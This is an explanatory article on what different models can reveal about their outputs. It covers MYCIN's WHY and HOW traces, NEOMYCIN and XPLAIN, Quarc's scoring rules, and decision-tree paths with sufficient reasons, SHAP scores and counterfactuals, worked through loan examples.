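# What different AI models can explain about their own reasoning: rule-based question answering, decision trees, Naive Bayes and face recognition networks

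## What it means for a model to explain its own output

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. A model is a procedure, usually fitted to past examples, that turns the measured properties of a case (its features) into an output such as a class, a score or an answer. Researchers have tried to produce explanations since the 1970s, when programs first used hand-written medical rules to produce advice for physicians. Interest returned with deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of learned numbers.

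Systems differ greatly in what they provide to explain an output. IBM Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, provides its chosen answer's scores on various kinds of evidence. A decision tree that approves loans provides the few tests applied to a given application. A spam filter built on Naive Bayes, a method that weighs each word separately, provides a list of words and how much each raised or lowered the score. A face matcher built on a deep neural network provides a distance between two lists of numbers and the equations that produced them.

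### Computation, report and reason

People use "explanation" for three things that can differ greatly: the model's computation itself, a report that someone extracts from it, and a reason that a person can use.

Anyone who has a model can always inspect its full computation. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that revealing all of a neural network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. The paper's example is ResNet, an image classification network with about 50 million learned parameters. ResNet performs about 10 billion operations on a single image, and a person checking one per second would need more than 300 years to get through them.

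A report of how a model reached its output includes only selected parts of the computation, and something outside the model has to produce it. A decision tree stores a set of tests, and a Naive Bayes model stores a table of probabilities. Neither contains a routine for describing itself, so a person or a reporting program reads the path from the tree or the weights from the Naive Bayes model. People who say that a tree "explains itself" mean only that this report is easy to write. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a separate component that printed the rules behind a conclusion (Preece, 2018, *Asking 'Why' in AI*).

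Whether a model's report on its output gives a usable reason depends on the reader. MYCIN's developers wanted to check whether the rules had fired correctly, while its users wanted reasons to trust its advice. Preece doubts that the weights of a multi-layer network would inform either group.

### A loan refused

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a bank's decision tree has three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant earns at least £45,000, whether she has a guarantor, and whether she missed a payment in the past year. The tree tests income first. If the income is too low, it tests for a guarantor, and without one the output is "refuse". Applicants with enough income or a guarantor go on to the payment test, where the output is "refuse" if they missed a payment and "approve" otherwise. Ana earns £30,000, has no guarantor and missed no payments in the past year, so her output is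 "refuse".

The explanation of this one output is that her income was under £45,000 and she had no guarantor. An explanation of the whole model has to cover all eight combinations of the features. It is that the bank approves applicants with a clean record who also have either an income of at least £45,000 or a guarantor. These two explanations are about equally long, but in larger models the second can be much longer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a credit model with hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The full model might take pages to write out, but the bank needs to show a client only one condition that she meets.

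A contribution is the amount one feature adds to or subtracts from a model's score for one output. In a model that adds up points, the contributions are the terms of the sum. A tree has no such sum, so finding contributions takes a further calculation. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a popular one, the SHAP score. If "approve" counts as 1, "refuse" counts as 0, and the eight combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/8. Ana's output is 0. The SHAP score divides this fall of 3/8 among the features by fixing them at Ana's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each makes. Her income gets −7/24, the missing guarantor −7/24 and the clean record +5/24, which add up to −3/8. A different mix of applicants would change these figures even if the tree stayed the same.

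A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is told that the bank refused him at an income of £30,000 but would have made an offer at £45,000. The same is true of Ana, and she would also have got the loan if she had had a guarantor. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several such statements, since the smallest change may not be the most useful. Rudin objects that the applicant needs to know which change would be easiest for her, and that the lender generally does not know how hard it would be for her to get a raise or a guarantor.

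Suppose the bank writes to Ana that her employment history is too short. She may believe it, because lenders do consider employment history, but the tree has no feature for it. The explanation is plausible (people find it convincing) but not faithful (it does not report what produced the output). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this combination may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a convincing account of a risk score. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

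One thought experiment shows how testing explanations on users can mislead. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs. But they would reveal nothing about how the model reached its outputs.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. LIME, for example, alters an input in many small ways, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Ana's SHAP scores are also post-hoc. They are calculated exactly from averages that the tree itself never computed.

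### What was enough for the output

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are, and from which none can be dropped. Write *f* for the model and *x* for the input. A set *S* of features is a sufficient reason for the output *f*(*x*) if

for every input *z*: if *z* agrees with *x* on every feature in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*),

and no smaller set inside *S* has this property. Marques-Silva uses the name "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, note that the idea entered this literature as the "PI-explanation", after the prime implicants of logic.

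Ana's sufficient reason is her income together with the missing guarantor. Any applicant who matches her on both is refused, whatever their payment record. Both features are necessary. For example, the missing guarantor alone does not guarantee a refusal, because an applicant without one would still get the loan with a clean record and an income of £50,000 a year. Ana's clean record is not part of the sufficient reason, although it had a SHAP score of +5/24, because it raised the average output in the SHAP calculation but did not help secure the refusal.

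Ben has Ana's income, no guarantor and a missed payment. He has two sufficient reasons for refusal, the one he shares with Ana and the missed payment alone. The tree's path shows only the income and the guarantor, because the refusal came before the payment test. A letter that reported this path would be faithful, but Ben could wrongly conclude from it that a better salary would get him the loan. He would need a clean record as well as either a better salary or a guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for outputs with a single sufficient reason, so on their usage we can say that the bank refused Ana because of her income and missing guarantor, but we can't use "because" to explain Ben's refusal.

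The definition has some awkward consequences. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one input to a tree can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so somebody has to choose which to report. *ReasonX* (2026) points out that a path may also contain tests that a sufficient reason would drop. For many models, finding a sufficient reason takes a great deal of computing. And because "every input" includes combinations of features that no real applicant has, a sufficient reason may list a feature that matters only for those combinations.

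### Three senses of transparency

Researchers often call trees and linear models transparent and neural networks opaque. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that the word covers at least three properties:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the whole model and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state.
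- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution.

Ana's tree has the first property because it is tiny. Lipton warns that a deep tree, a long rule list or a linear model with very many features can lack it, and may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. He suggests judging the size of the model separately from the work needed to compute one output. A tree twenty tests deep can have more than a million end points, but each applicant passes through at most twenty tests. A clerk could therefore follow any one refusal without understanding the bank's overall policy.

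Decomposability is also fragile, because the meaning of a weight depends on which other features the model includes. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model was trained, so a proof that training converges does not explain anything about Ana's loan.

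*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) still sorts models by these headings, placing decision trees under simulatability and Naive Bayes under algorithmic transparency. The single label seems too narrow for Naive Bayes, because the model also breaks down into one term per feature.

### The case for models that are their own explanation

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In her view, an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. A second model built to explain an opaque one must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and a user cannot tell which ones, the user has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

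Even if a second model matches the first model's outputs, it may not explain them, because it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could mimic the scores by using race even if COMPAS did not.

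Her argument also depends on the claim that interpretable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones, at least on tables of meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three learned rules using only age, sex and number of prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She therefore considers a rule against deploying an opaque model where an interpretable one performs as well.

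The evidence on accuracy favours Rudin's view but is incomplete. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which search for very compact models take significantly longer to train. They compared these methods only with one another, so their results cannot show how much more accurate an opaque model would have been. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which sum a separate term for each feature, remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features acting together. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is much harder to define.

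Jacovi and Goldberg object to the label "inherently interpretable", arguing that it is a claim that needs checking. They cite attention, a mechanism in neural networks that weights parts of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until later tests cast doubt on their faithfulness. Rudin's argument that a second model must make errors applies only to models that stand in for the whole original. A sufficient reason can be exactly true of one output while leaving out nearly everything else, provided that someone can compute it. Rudin's position should be easiest to defend for short rule lists and small trees, and hardest for face recognition.

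### Four questions for any model

An explanation can be good in one respect and useless in another, as Ben's letter would be, so it is worth asking about each separately:

1. What did the model compute?
2. What sufficed for the output?
3. What would have changed the output?
4. Does the stated reason hold in the world?

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) puts the questions about sufficiency and change in exact logical form. It treats any classifier as a function from inputs to classes. In one example, a Naive Bayes model judges from three medical tests whether a patient is pregnant, and a decision graph gives the same answer for every combination of results. The two have identical sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, though one multiplies probabilities and the other follows branches. These explanations therefore don't show what a model computed to reach its answer.

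Inspecting a model cannot show whether its reason for an output holds in the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. An explanation that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have described the model accurately. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed urgent care would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

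## Rule-based systems: showing which rules fired

A rule-based system consists of if-then rules that people wrote by hand and an interpreter, the program that chooses which rule to try next. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the rule fires and the interpreter records its conclusion. The natural explanation of an output is a trace of the rules that fired in reaching it.

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a version with 200 rules. By 1978, MYCIN had almost 500.

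### Rules and certainty factors

Scott, Clancey and colleagues use Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Under this rule, if an organism grown in a laboratory from a patient's sample is round and Gram-negative (a standard stain leaves it pink, not violet), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.

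The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 for how strongly the conditions count for or against the conclusion. The factors came from medical experts' judgement. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, notes that in many rules the factor combines probability with the drawbacks and benefits of acting on the conclusion. So 0.8 does not mean that 80% of organisms meeting the conditions are *Neisseria*. When the conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by their certainty.

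Often several rules support the same conclusion. If one gives it certainty *a* and another gives it certainty *b*, both positive, the combined certainty is

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

If two rules support a conclusion with certainties of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes half of it. Further rules can bring the total closer to 1 but never past it.

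The order in which the two rules fire changes each rule's share of the total, but not the total itself. The weaker rule adds 0.2 if it fires second and 0.5 if it fires first. Averaging over the two orders, as the SHAP score does, would give the stronger rule a contribution of 0.45 and the weaker rule 0.35. MYCIN doesn't average over orders, so people reading its traces should take the firing order into account.

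### From a goal back to a question

MYCIN works by backward chaining. It starts from something it has to establish, finds the rules that could establish it, and turns their unsettled conditions into new goals. When no rule can settle a goal, it puts a question to the physician. Scott and colleagues give an example that runs as follows:

1. The goal is the identity of the organism. Rule 003 can help, but it needs to have the organism's category, meaning the family of bacteria it belongs to.
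2. The category becomes the new goal. Rule 037 assigns an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli*, with certainty 0.8 if it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen) and if the patient did not catch it in hospital.
3. MYCIN has already established the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement. No rule draws conclusions about where the patient caught the infection, so MYCIN asks.

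As it runs, MYCIN stores each goal, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. The developers called this record the history tree. They also built every rule from a library of about 60 components and gave each component an English template, so the explanation program can print any rule in English. Shortliffe's earlier version of Rule 037 has no condition about hospitals. Once someone added that condition to the rule, the printed explanation would include it without anyone rewriting the text.

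### The WHY and HOW commands

When the program asks a question, the physician can type WHY. The program finds the goal that prompted the question and the rule that needs this goal, then prints the rule, listing the conditions already settled separately from those still open. Typing WHY again moves up to the rule that needs the first rule's conclusion, and so on to the top of the tree.

HOW searches down the tree instead of up. The physician picks a statement that MYCIN has made, and the program looks below it for its source, which is one or more rules, an answer the physician gave earlier, or both.

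The following dialogue is a shortened and reworded reconstruction of a consultation that Scott and colleagues print. It begins after MYCIN has asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

| Physician's command | MYCIN's reply (reconstructed) | Place in the history tree |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | The answer will help determine the organism's category. The organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative. If the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. [Rule 037] | One level up from the question |
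| WHY | The category will help determine the organism's identity. [Rule 003] | Two levels up |
| HOW (facultative) | Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. | Down to a rule |
| HOW (Gram-negative) | You said so, in question 11. | Down to an earlier answer |

These answers are faithful because the program reads them from the record of the run and from the rules. But the program cannot read the interpreter's code, so the developers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines that answer questions. If someone changed the interpreter without updating those routines, the explanations could be wrong.

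### Reading a trace for *E. coli*

In another consultation, MYCIN gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.74 and *Bacteroides* 0.7, and gave six other organisms much lower certainties. The physician had already suggested *E. coli* with certainty 0.3. When asked how it reached its conclusion, MYCIN listed three rules with the figures 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

These figures are running totals. The 0.74 beside Rule 003 includes the physician's 0.3 and the effect of the two earlier rules. If we start from 0.3 and work the combining formula backwards, the rules' separate strengths are about 0.24 for Rule 021, 0.15 for Rule 084 and 0.42 for Rule 003.

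By the same arithmetic, *E. coli* would have reached only about 0.69 without Rule 084, just below *Bacteroides*, with everything else unchanged. Removing the weakest of the three rules would therefore have changed which organism came first. MYCIN did not print this counterfactual, and a physician could not easily see it from the list, though anyone with the rules could calculate it.

MYCIN could answer some questions about why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program searched for every rule that could have led to that conclusion and found only Rule 033. That rule requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that this one was a rod. The reply identifies a condition that blocked the conclusion, but meeting that condition might not have been enough, because the rule's other conditions might have failed too.

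### Quarc: rules that award points

MYCIN answers questions about one patient by chaining rules together. *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests* (Riloff and Thelen, 2000) describes Quarc, which answers questions about a short story without chaining rules. Quarc has a separate set of hand-written rules for each type of question (who, what, when, where and why). Each rule that applies to a sentence awards it points, and Quarc returns the sentence with the highest total. IBM Watson also used some hand-written rules, but Quarc depends on them entirely.

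For a "where" question, the rules give a sentence 6 points for each verb it shares with the question and 3 for any other shared word. Very common words don't count, and different forms of a word are treated as the same word. The sentence gets 4 more points if it contains a preposition of place, such as "in" or "near", and 6 more if it contains a place name. An invented example has a three-sentence story and the question "Where did Rosa find the fossil?"

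| Sentence | Points awarded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa hunts for fossils with her father. | "Rosa" 3, "fossil" 3 | 6 |
| She found one in Montana last spring. | "find" 6, preposition 4, place name 6 | 16 |
| A museum in Ohio will show the fossil. | "fossil" 3, preposition 4, place name 6 | 13 |

Quarc would choose the sentence about Montana, and the complete explanation is that three rules gave it a total of 16 points: the verb matched, and the sentence had a preposition of place and a place name. Quarc adds the points from each rule, so the order of the rules does not matter.

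The explanation also shows how little Quarc relied on. None of these rules connects "she" with Rosa or "one" with the fossil. If the story had read "She dug one up in Montana", the sentence would have lost its 6 points for the verb and finished with 10. Quarc would then have answered with the museum in Ohio, which had 13 points, and a reader could have checked those points just as easily.

Riloff and Thelen ran Quarc on reading tests for American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6. Quarc found the correct sentence 40% of the time. It did best on "when" questions, at 55%, and worst on "what" and "why" questions, at 28% each. Most of its traces would therefore have accurately shown how it reached a wrong answer.

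### Reasons that MYCIN's rules omit

MYCIN's rules were based on much more knowledge than Quarc's, and formal evaluations had found that MYCIN was good at diagnosis. Clancey therefore expected the rules to be good teaching material. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used them to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped students.

The rules did not include their medical reasons, which limited the explanations. For example, MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth, but the rule included only the age and the drug. A physician who typed WHY could learn that MYCIN needed the patient's age to apply this rule, but not the reason for the rule.

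Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds. Some rules identify an organism by its known properties, some follow from definitions, and some rest on everyday facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. A teacher can justify these just by stating the property, definition or fact. The rest are causal and harder to justify, because a causal account can always go into more detail. A teacher explaining the tetracycline rule could go as far as the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggested stopping at an idea the student already accepts, such as that discoloured teeth are undesirable.

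MYCIN's strategy was also hard to recover from its rules. One rule about meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking, but in the printed rule it looks like another piece of medical evidence. At other points the order of questions was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because the first came from a rule with a lower number.

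Omitting these reasons does not make MYCIN's traces unfaithful. MYCIN never used the chemistry of tetracycline, so a trace that included it would have reported a step that did not occur. Clancey found that physicians, too, often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed. The missing reasons matter for judging whether a rule is correct, for example when a physician must decide whether to override it for an unusual patient.

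### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

To supply medical reasons, Clancey wrote a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, the program printed that the condition lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know how the bacteria get from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

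To make the strategy visible, he rebuilt MYCIN's rules as NEOMYCIN, which keeps the medical rules separate from meta-rules, or rules about what to do next. After one meta-rule has dealt with the common causes of a suspected disease, another directs the system to pursue the unusual ones. For bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the organisms stored under "unusual causes" and investigates each in turn. As it does so, it asks whether the patient's defences are generally weakened before it asks specifically about a low white blood cell count. Because the meta-rules control the order of work, a trace that includes them can explain the strategy faithfully.

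Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) tried another way to supply the missing reasons. Their prototype reasoned with causal rules from the start and adjusted its explanations to suit the user.

William Swartout had found the same problem in a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses only slightly too high. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked him questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a value or what its questions meant, but others asked why its advice was sensible. The program could translate its code into English, but this did not answer the last kind of question. When a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, its answer was that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as part of checking sensitivities, as part of beginning therapy. Its explanations also included bookkeeping steps,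 such as adding a condition to its list of reasons for reducing the dose.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Only the person who wrote the recipe needed to know that. Swartout's solution was to have a program write the digitalis advisor and record the decisions it made while writing it.

The program-writer divides the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals until it reaches basic operations. It uses stores of causal facts and general methods. One method avoids drug toxicity by checking for any finding that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug and reducing the dose if that finding is present. The program-writer searches the causal facts for such findings and gets two, high calcium and low potassium. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its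 natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The program-writer then produces a check for each finding and saves the causal facts that led to it.

When a physician asks why XPLAIN needs the potassium level, the program uses those saved facts to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase this tendency, so the advisor lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

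This explanation accurately describes how the advisor came to include the check. Unlike MYCIN's traces, it does not record the reasoning in a particular run, because the finished advisor can run the check without consulting any causal facts. XPLAIN cannot give a medical reason for any numerical weights the program needs, because the developer supplies them. It also cannot clear up confusion about terms, such as when one person in the trials wondered whether abnormal but steady kidney function counted as "stable".

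### Which explanations persuade users

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared three types of explanation that these systems had introduced: traces of the system's reasoning, justifications for it, and accounts of its overall strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system that offered all three. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

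This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that users want more than a list of rules. But the experiment was small, and it measured acceptance, which is closer to an explanation's plausibility than to its faithfulness. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields would also find it hardest to notice a persuasive justification for bad advice.

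The doctoral dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* gives some reason for this worry. It found that justifications strongly affected how people judged an expert system, raising or lowering even their ratings of things the justifications had no bearing on, such as ease of use. It also found that having to press a single key to see an explanation may affect whether people look at it. MYCIN's users had to type WHY or HOW for each step, so many may never have read far enough up or down the tree to find a rule they disagreed with.

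## Decision trees: the tests along one path

A decision tree's trace is much shorter than MYCIN's, which users had to work through one command at a time. It contains only the tests on one case's path from the top of the tree to a leaf, the end point that holds the output. A learning program uses past examples to choose the tests, so nobody has to write them by hand.

### Learning a loan tree

Suppose a second bank has records of 100 past loans:

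| Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, high income | 19 | 1 |
| Low debt, low income | 17 | 3 |
| High debt, high income | 15 | 5 |
| High debt, low income | 9 | 31 |

The program starts with all the loans in one group and looks for the test that best separates the repaid loans from the defaults. How mixed a group is is often measured by its Gini impurity, the chance that two loans drawn at random from the group (putting the first back before drawing the second) have different outcomes. If a share *p* of the group repaid, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 when every loan had the same outcome and 0.5 when half defaulted. For the whole set it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

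If the program tests debt, it gets 40 low-debt loans, of which 36 were repaid, and 60 high-debt loans, of which 24 were repaid. The impurities are 0.18 and 0.48. Weighted by the size of each group, the average is

0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.36.

The same sum for income gives about 0.40, so the program tests debt first.

It then repeats the search inside each group. Most low-debt borrowers repaid whatever their income, so a further test there would not change the output, and the program stops. Among high-debt borrowers, income separates 20 loans that mostly ended well from 40 that mostly did not. The finished tree is:

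1. If debt is low, approve.
2. Otherwise, if income is high, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

To classify a new applicant, the bank starts at the top of the tree and follows the answers down to a leaf. The tree gives the right output for 82 of the 100 loans it learned from, though it may do worse on new ones.

This method is greedy, which means it takes the best test available at each point and never checks whether a worse first test would have led to a smaller tree. It can also miss a pattern in which two features matter only together, because neither separates the classes when tested alone. Some newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, but finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

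### An approval with one test too many

Carla has high debt and a high income. Her path reads "high debt and high income, so approved". This is a faithful trace of the tests that led to her approval, but it is misleading as a reason for it. The bank lends to anyone with a high income, whatever their debt, so her income is the only sufficient reason. Carla could easily conclude from the path that her debt had helped her.

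The leaf also gives a confidence. Of the 20 past borrowers who reached Carla's leaf, 15 repaid, so the tree's confidence that she will repay is 75%. With so few loans, one different outcome would have changed that figure by five percentage points.

The 75% confidence applies to borrowers who followed the whole path. Among all 40 high-income borrowers, 34 repaid, which is 85%. If the bank shortened Carla's explanation to "high income" but kept the 75%, it would be giving the wrong figure for high-income borrowers. Her debt did not affect the approval, but it lowered the estimated chance that she would repay.

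If the bank used that estimate to set Carla's interest rate, her debt might belong in the explanation after all. Marques-Silva extends sufficient reasons to numerical outputs by choosing a tolerance and treating the output as unchanged if it moves by no more than that amount. If Carla's income is fixed and her debt can vary, the estimate could be 75% or 90%, so her income alone would be a sufficient reason at a tolerance of 15 percentage points, but not at 10.

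### Removing the unnecessary tests

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a simple procedure for reducing a path to a sufficient reason:

1. List the features tested on the path, with the values the path allows for each. Let all other features take any value.
2. Take one feature off the list, so that it can take any value too.
3. Search the tree from the top. At a test on a listed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path. At any other test, follow every branch.
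4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different output, put the feature back on the list. Otherwise leave it off.
5. Do the same for each remaining feature.

For Carla, the program first takes debt off the list. The search then follows both branches of the debt test. One branch ends at "approve" and the other leads to the income test, where her high income also leads to "approve", so debt stays off. When the program takes income off as well, the search reaches "refuse", so the program puts income back. The result is "high income, so approved".

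The program needs only one pass through the features. Letting more features vary can only make more leaves reachable, so a feature that the program had to put back would fail again if tested later. The program searches the tree at most once per feature, so the maximum number of steps is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features. For a tree with 1,000 nodes and 30 features, that is at most about 30,000 steps.

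The order in which the program tries the features can affect which sufficient reason it finds. The procedure guarantees that none of the features left on the list can be removed, but a different reason with fewer features may exist, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

Izza and colleagues offer a second version of the method, written as logical rules. A developer can add simple facts about which combinations of features occur, so that the search excludes combinations no real applicant has. The search stays fast, and these exclusions may allow it to drop more features.

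### How often paths say too much

Izza and colleagues tested trees for 67 public datasets with 2 to 58 features. They built the trees with two learning programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited it to six levels of tests. They ran Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older and faster program, with an option that prunes unhelpful branches.

On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary feature. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. The percentages vary widely between datasets, as the IAI rows in this table show. The last three rows are for trees from OSDT and GOSDT, which search for small, accurate trees.

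| Learner | Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with an unnecessary feature | Average share of features unnecessary on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAI | Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| IAI | Car | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| IAI | Bank | 57 | 5% | 18% |
| IAI | Pendigits | 61 | 0% | none |
| OSDT | COMPAS | 5 | 60% | 33% |
| OSDT | Tic-tac-toe | 8 | 75% | 43% |
| GOSDT | Monk2 | 9 | 55% | 31% |

The percentages for the optimised trees are coarse, because 60% of five paths is only three. Still, making a tree small clearly does not remove the problem. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, points out that these learners minimise a cost based on errors and tree size. A tree can be optimal by that measure and still have paths with unnecessary tests. In one such tree, a path tests five features, but two are enough, because all eight combinations of the other three give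 the same output.

No learning program can avoid unnecessary tests for every pattern in the data. For example, a tree that exactly follows a rule approving anyone who meets at least one of *m* conditions has to test the conditions one after another. An applicant who meets only the last one gets a path of *m* tests, although that condition alone was enough. The loan tree is the case where *m* = 2. If it tested income first, Carla's path would shrink to "high income", but an applicant with a low income and low debt would have an unnecessary test on his path.

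Izza and colleagues also checked example trees from textbooks and surveys going back to 1984, and every tree they list has at least one path with an unnecessary feature. In a tree from a medical application, 13 of the 20 paths have one. They warn that an unnecessary feature in an explanation could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

They conclude that people should not call trees interpretable if that means their explanations are short. This seems too strong for small trees. No path in the IAI trees had more than six tests, so when a quarter of the features on a path are unnecessary, that is only one or two features. A loan officer could read the full path in a few seconds. The greater danger is that she would treat every test on it as a condition for the loan. Removing the unnecessary tests would prevent this and take little time. Processing an IAI tree took 0.06 seconds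 on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

### Reading counterfactuals from other paths

A tree also shows which changes to the input would have changed its output. For each leaf with a different output, a program lists the applicant's features that fail a test on the path to that leaf. It then discards any list that includes every feature in a shorter list.

Dan has high debt and a low income, so the bank refused him a loan. Two paths in the tree lead to "approve". He fails only the debt test on one and only the income test on the other, so either a lower debt or a higher income would have got him the loan. If the tests had numerical thresholds, the paths would also show how much lower his debt or how much higher his income had to be.

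Eva has low debt and a high income, and her path reads "low debt, so approved". If her debt had been high, her income would still have got her the loan, because the only path to "refuse" requires both high debt and a low income. To work out that both features would have had to change, the program has to compare that path with all of Eva's values, including the income that her own path never tested.

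A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every counterfactual, because otherwise someone could make that change and get a different output while the reason still held. Dan has two counterfactuals with one feature each, so his sufficient reason needs both features. Eva has one counterfactual with two features, so her debt and her income are each a sufficient reason.

Each leaf yields at most one counterfactual, so there are never more counterfactuals than leaves, and the full list is quick to produce. There can be far more sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues found 39 for one path of length 10 in a tree learned with ITI, each with two to four features, and showing a customer all of them would hardly help her.

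### Deep paths and repeated tests

Long paths are harder to read, and most of a long path can be unnecessary. In a 48-level tree for thyroid data, Izza and colleagues report a path of length 40 whose sufficient reasons have only five or six features. A tree with 9,969 nodes had a path of length 48 whose only sufficient reason has nine features.

Part of the gap arises because ITI often tests one feature several times on the same path. Suppose a path checks that income is above £20,000, then at most £80,000, then above £45,000. A plain list would mention income three times, perhaps with tests on other features in between. A better report would merge the three income tests into "income above £45,000 and at most £80,000".

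That range is also more informative than the applicant's exact income, because it shows which other applicants the same reason covers. But it may be narrower than necessary, because the repair procedure keeps or drops income as a whole. It would keep the £80,000 limit even if the tree also approved everyone above it.

The confidence at a leaf also becomes less reliable as the tree gets deeper, because each leaf tends to have fewer examples. If 1,000 loans are spread evenly over 64 leaves, each leaf has about 16. A leaf with two loans, both repaid, would give a 100% confidence of repayment, although two loans are very little evidence.

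### Different trees from nearly the same data

Small changes in the data can produce a different tree. Suppose three of the 17 low-debt, low-income borrowers who repaid had defaulted instead. The average impurity after a debt test would rise to about 0.40, and after an income test it would fall to about 0.39. The program would now test income first and produce this tree:

1. If income is high, approve.
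2. Otherwise, if debt is low, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

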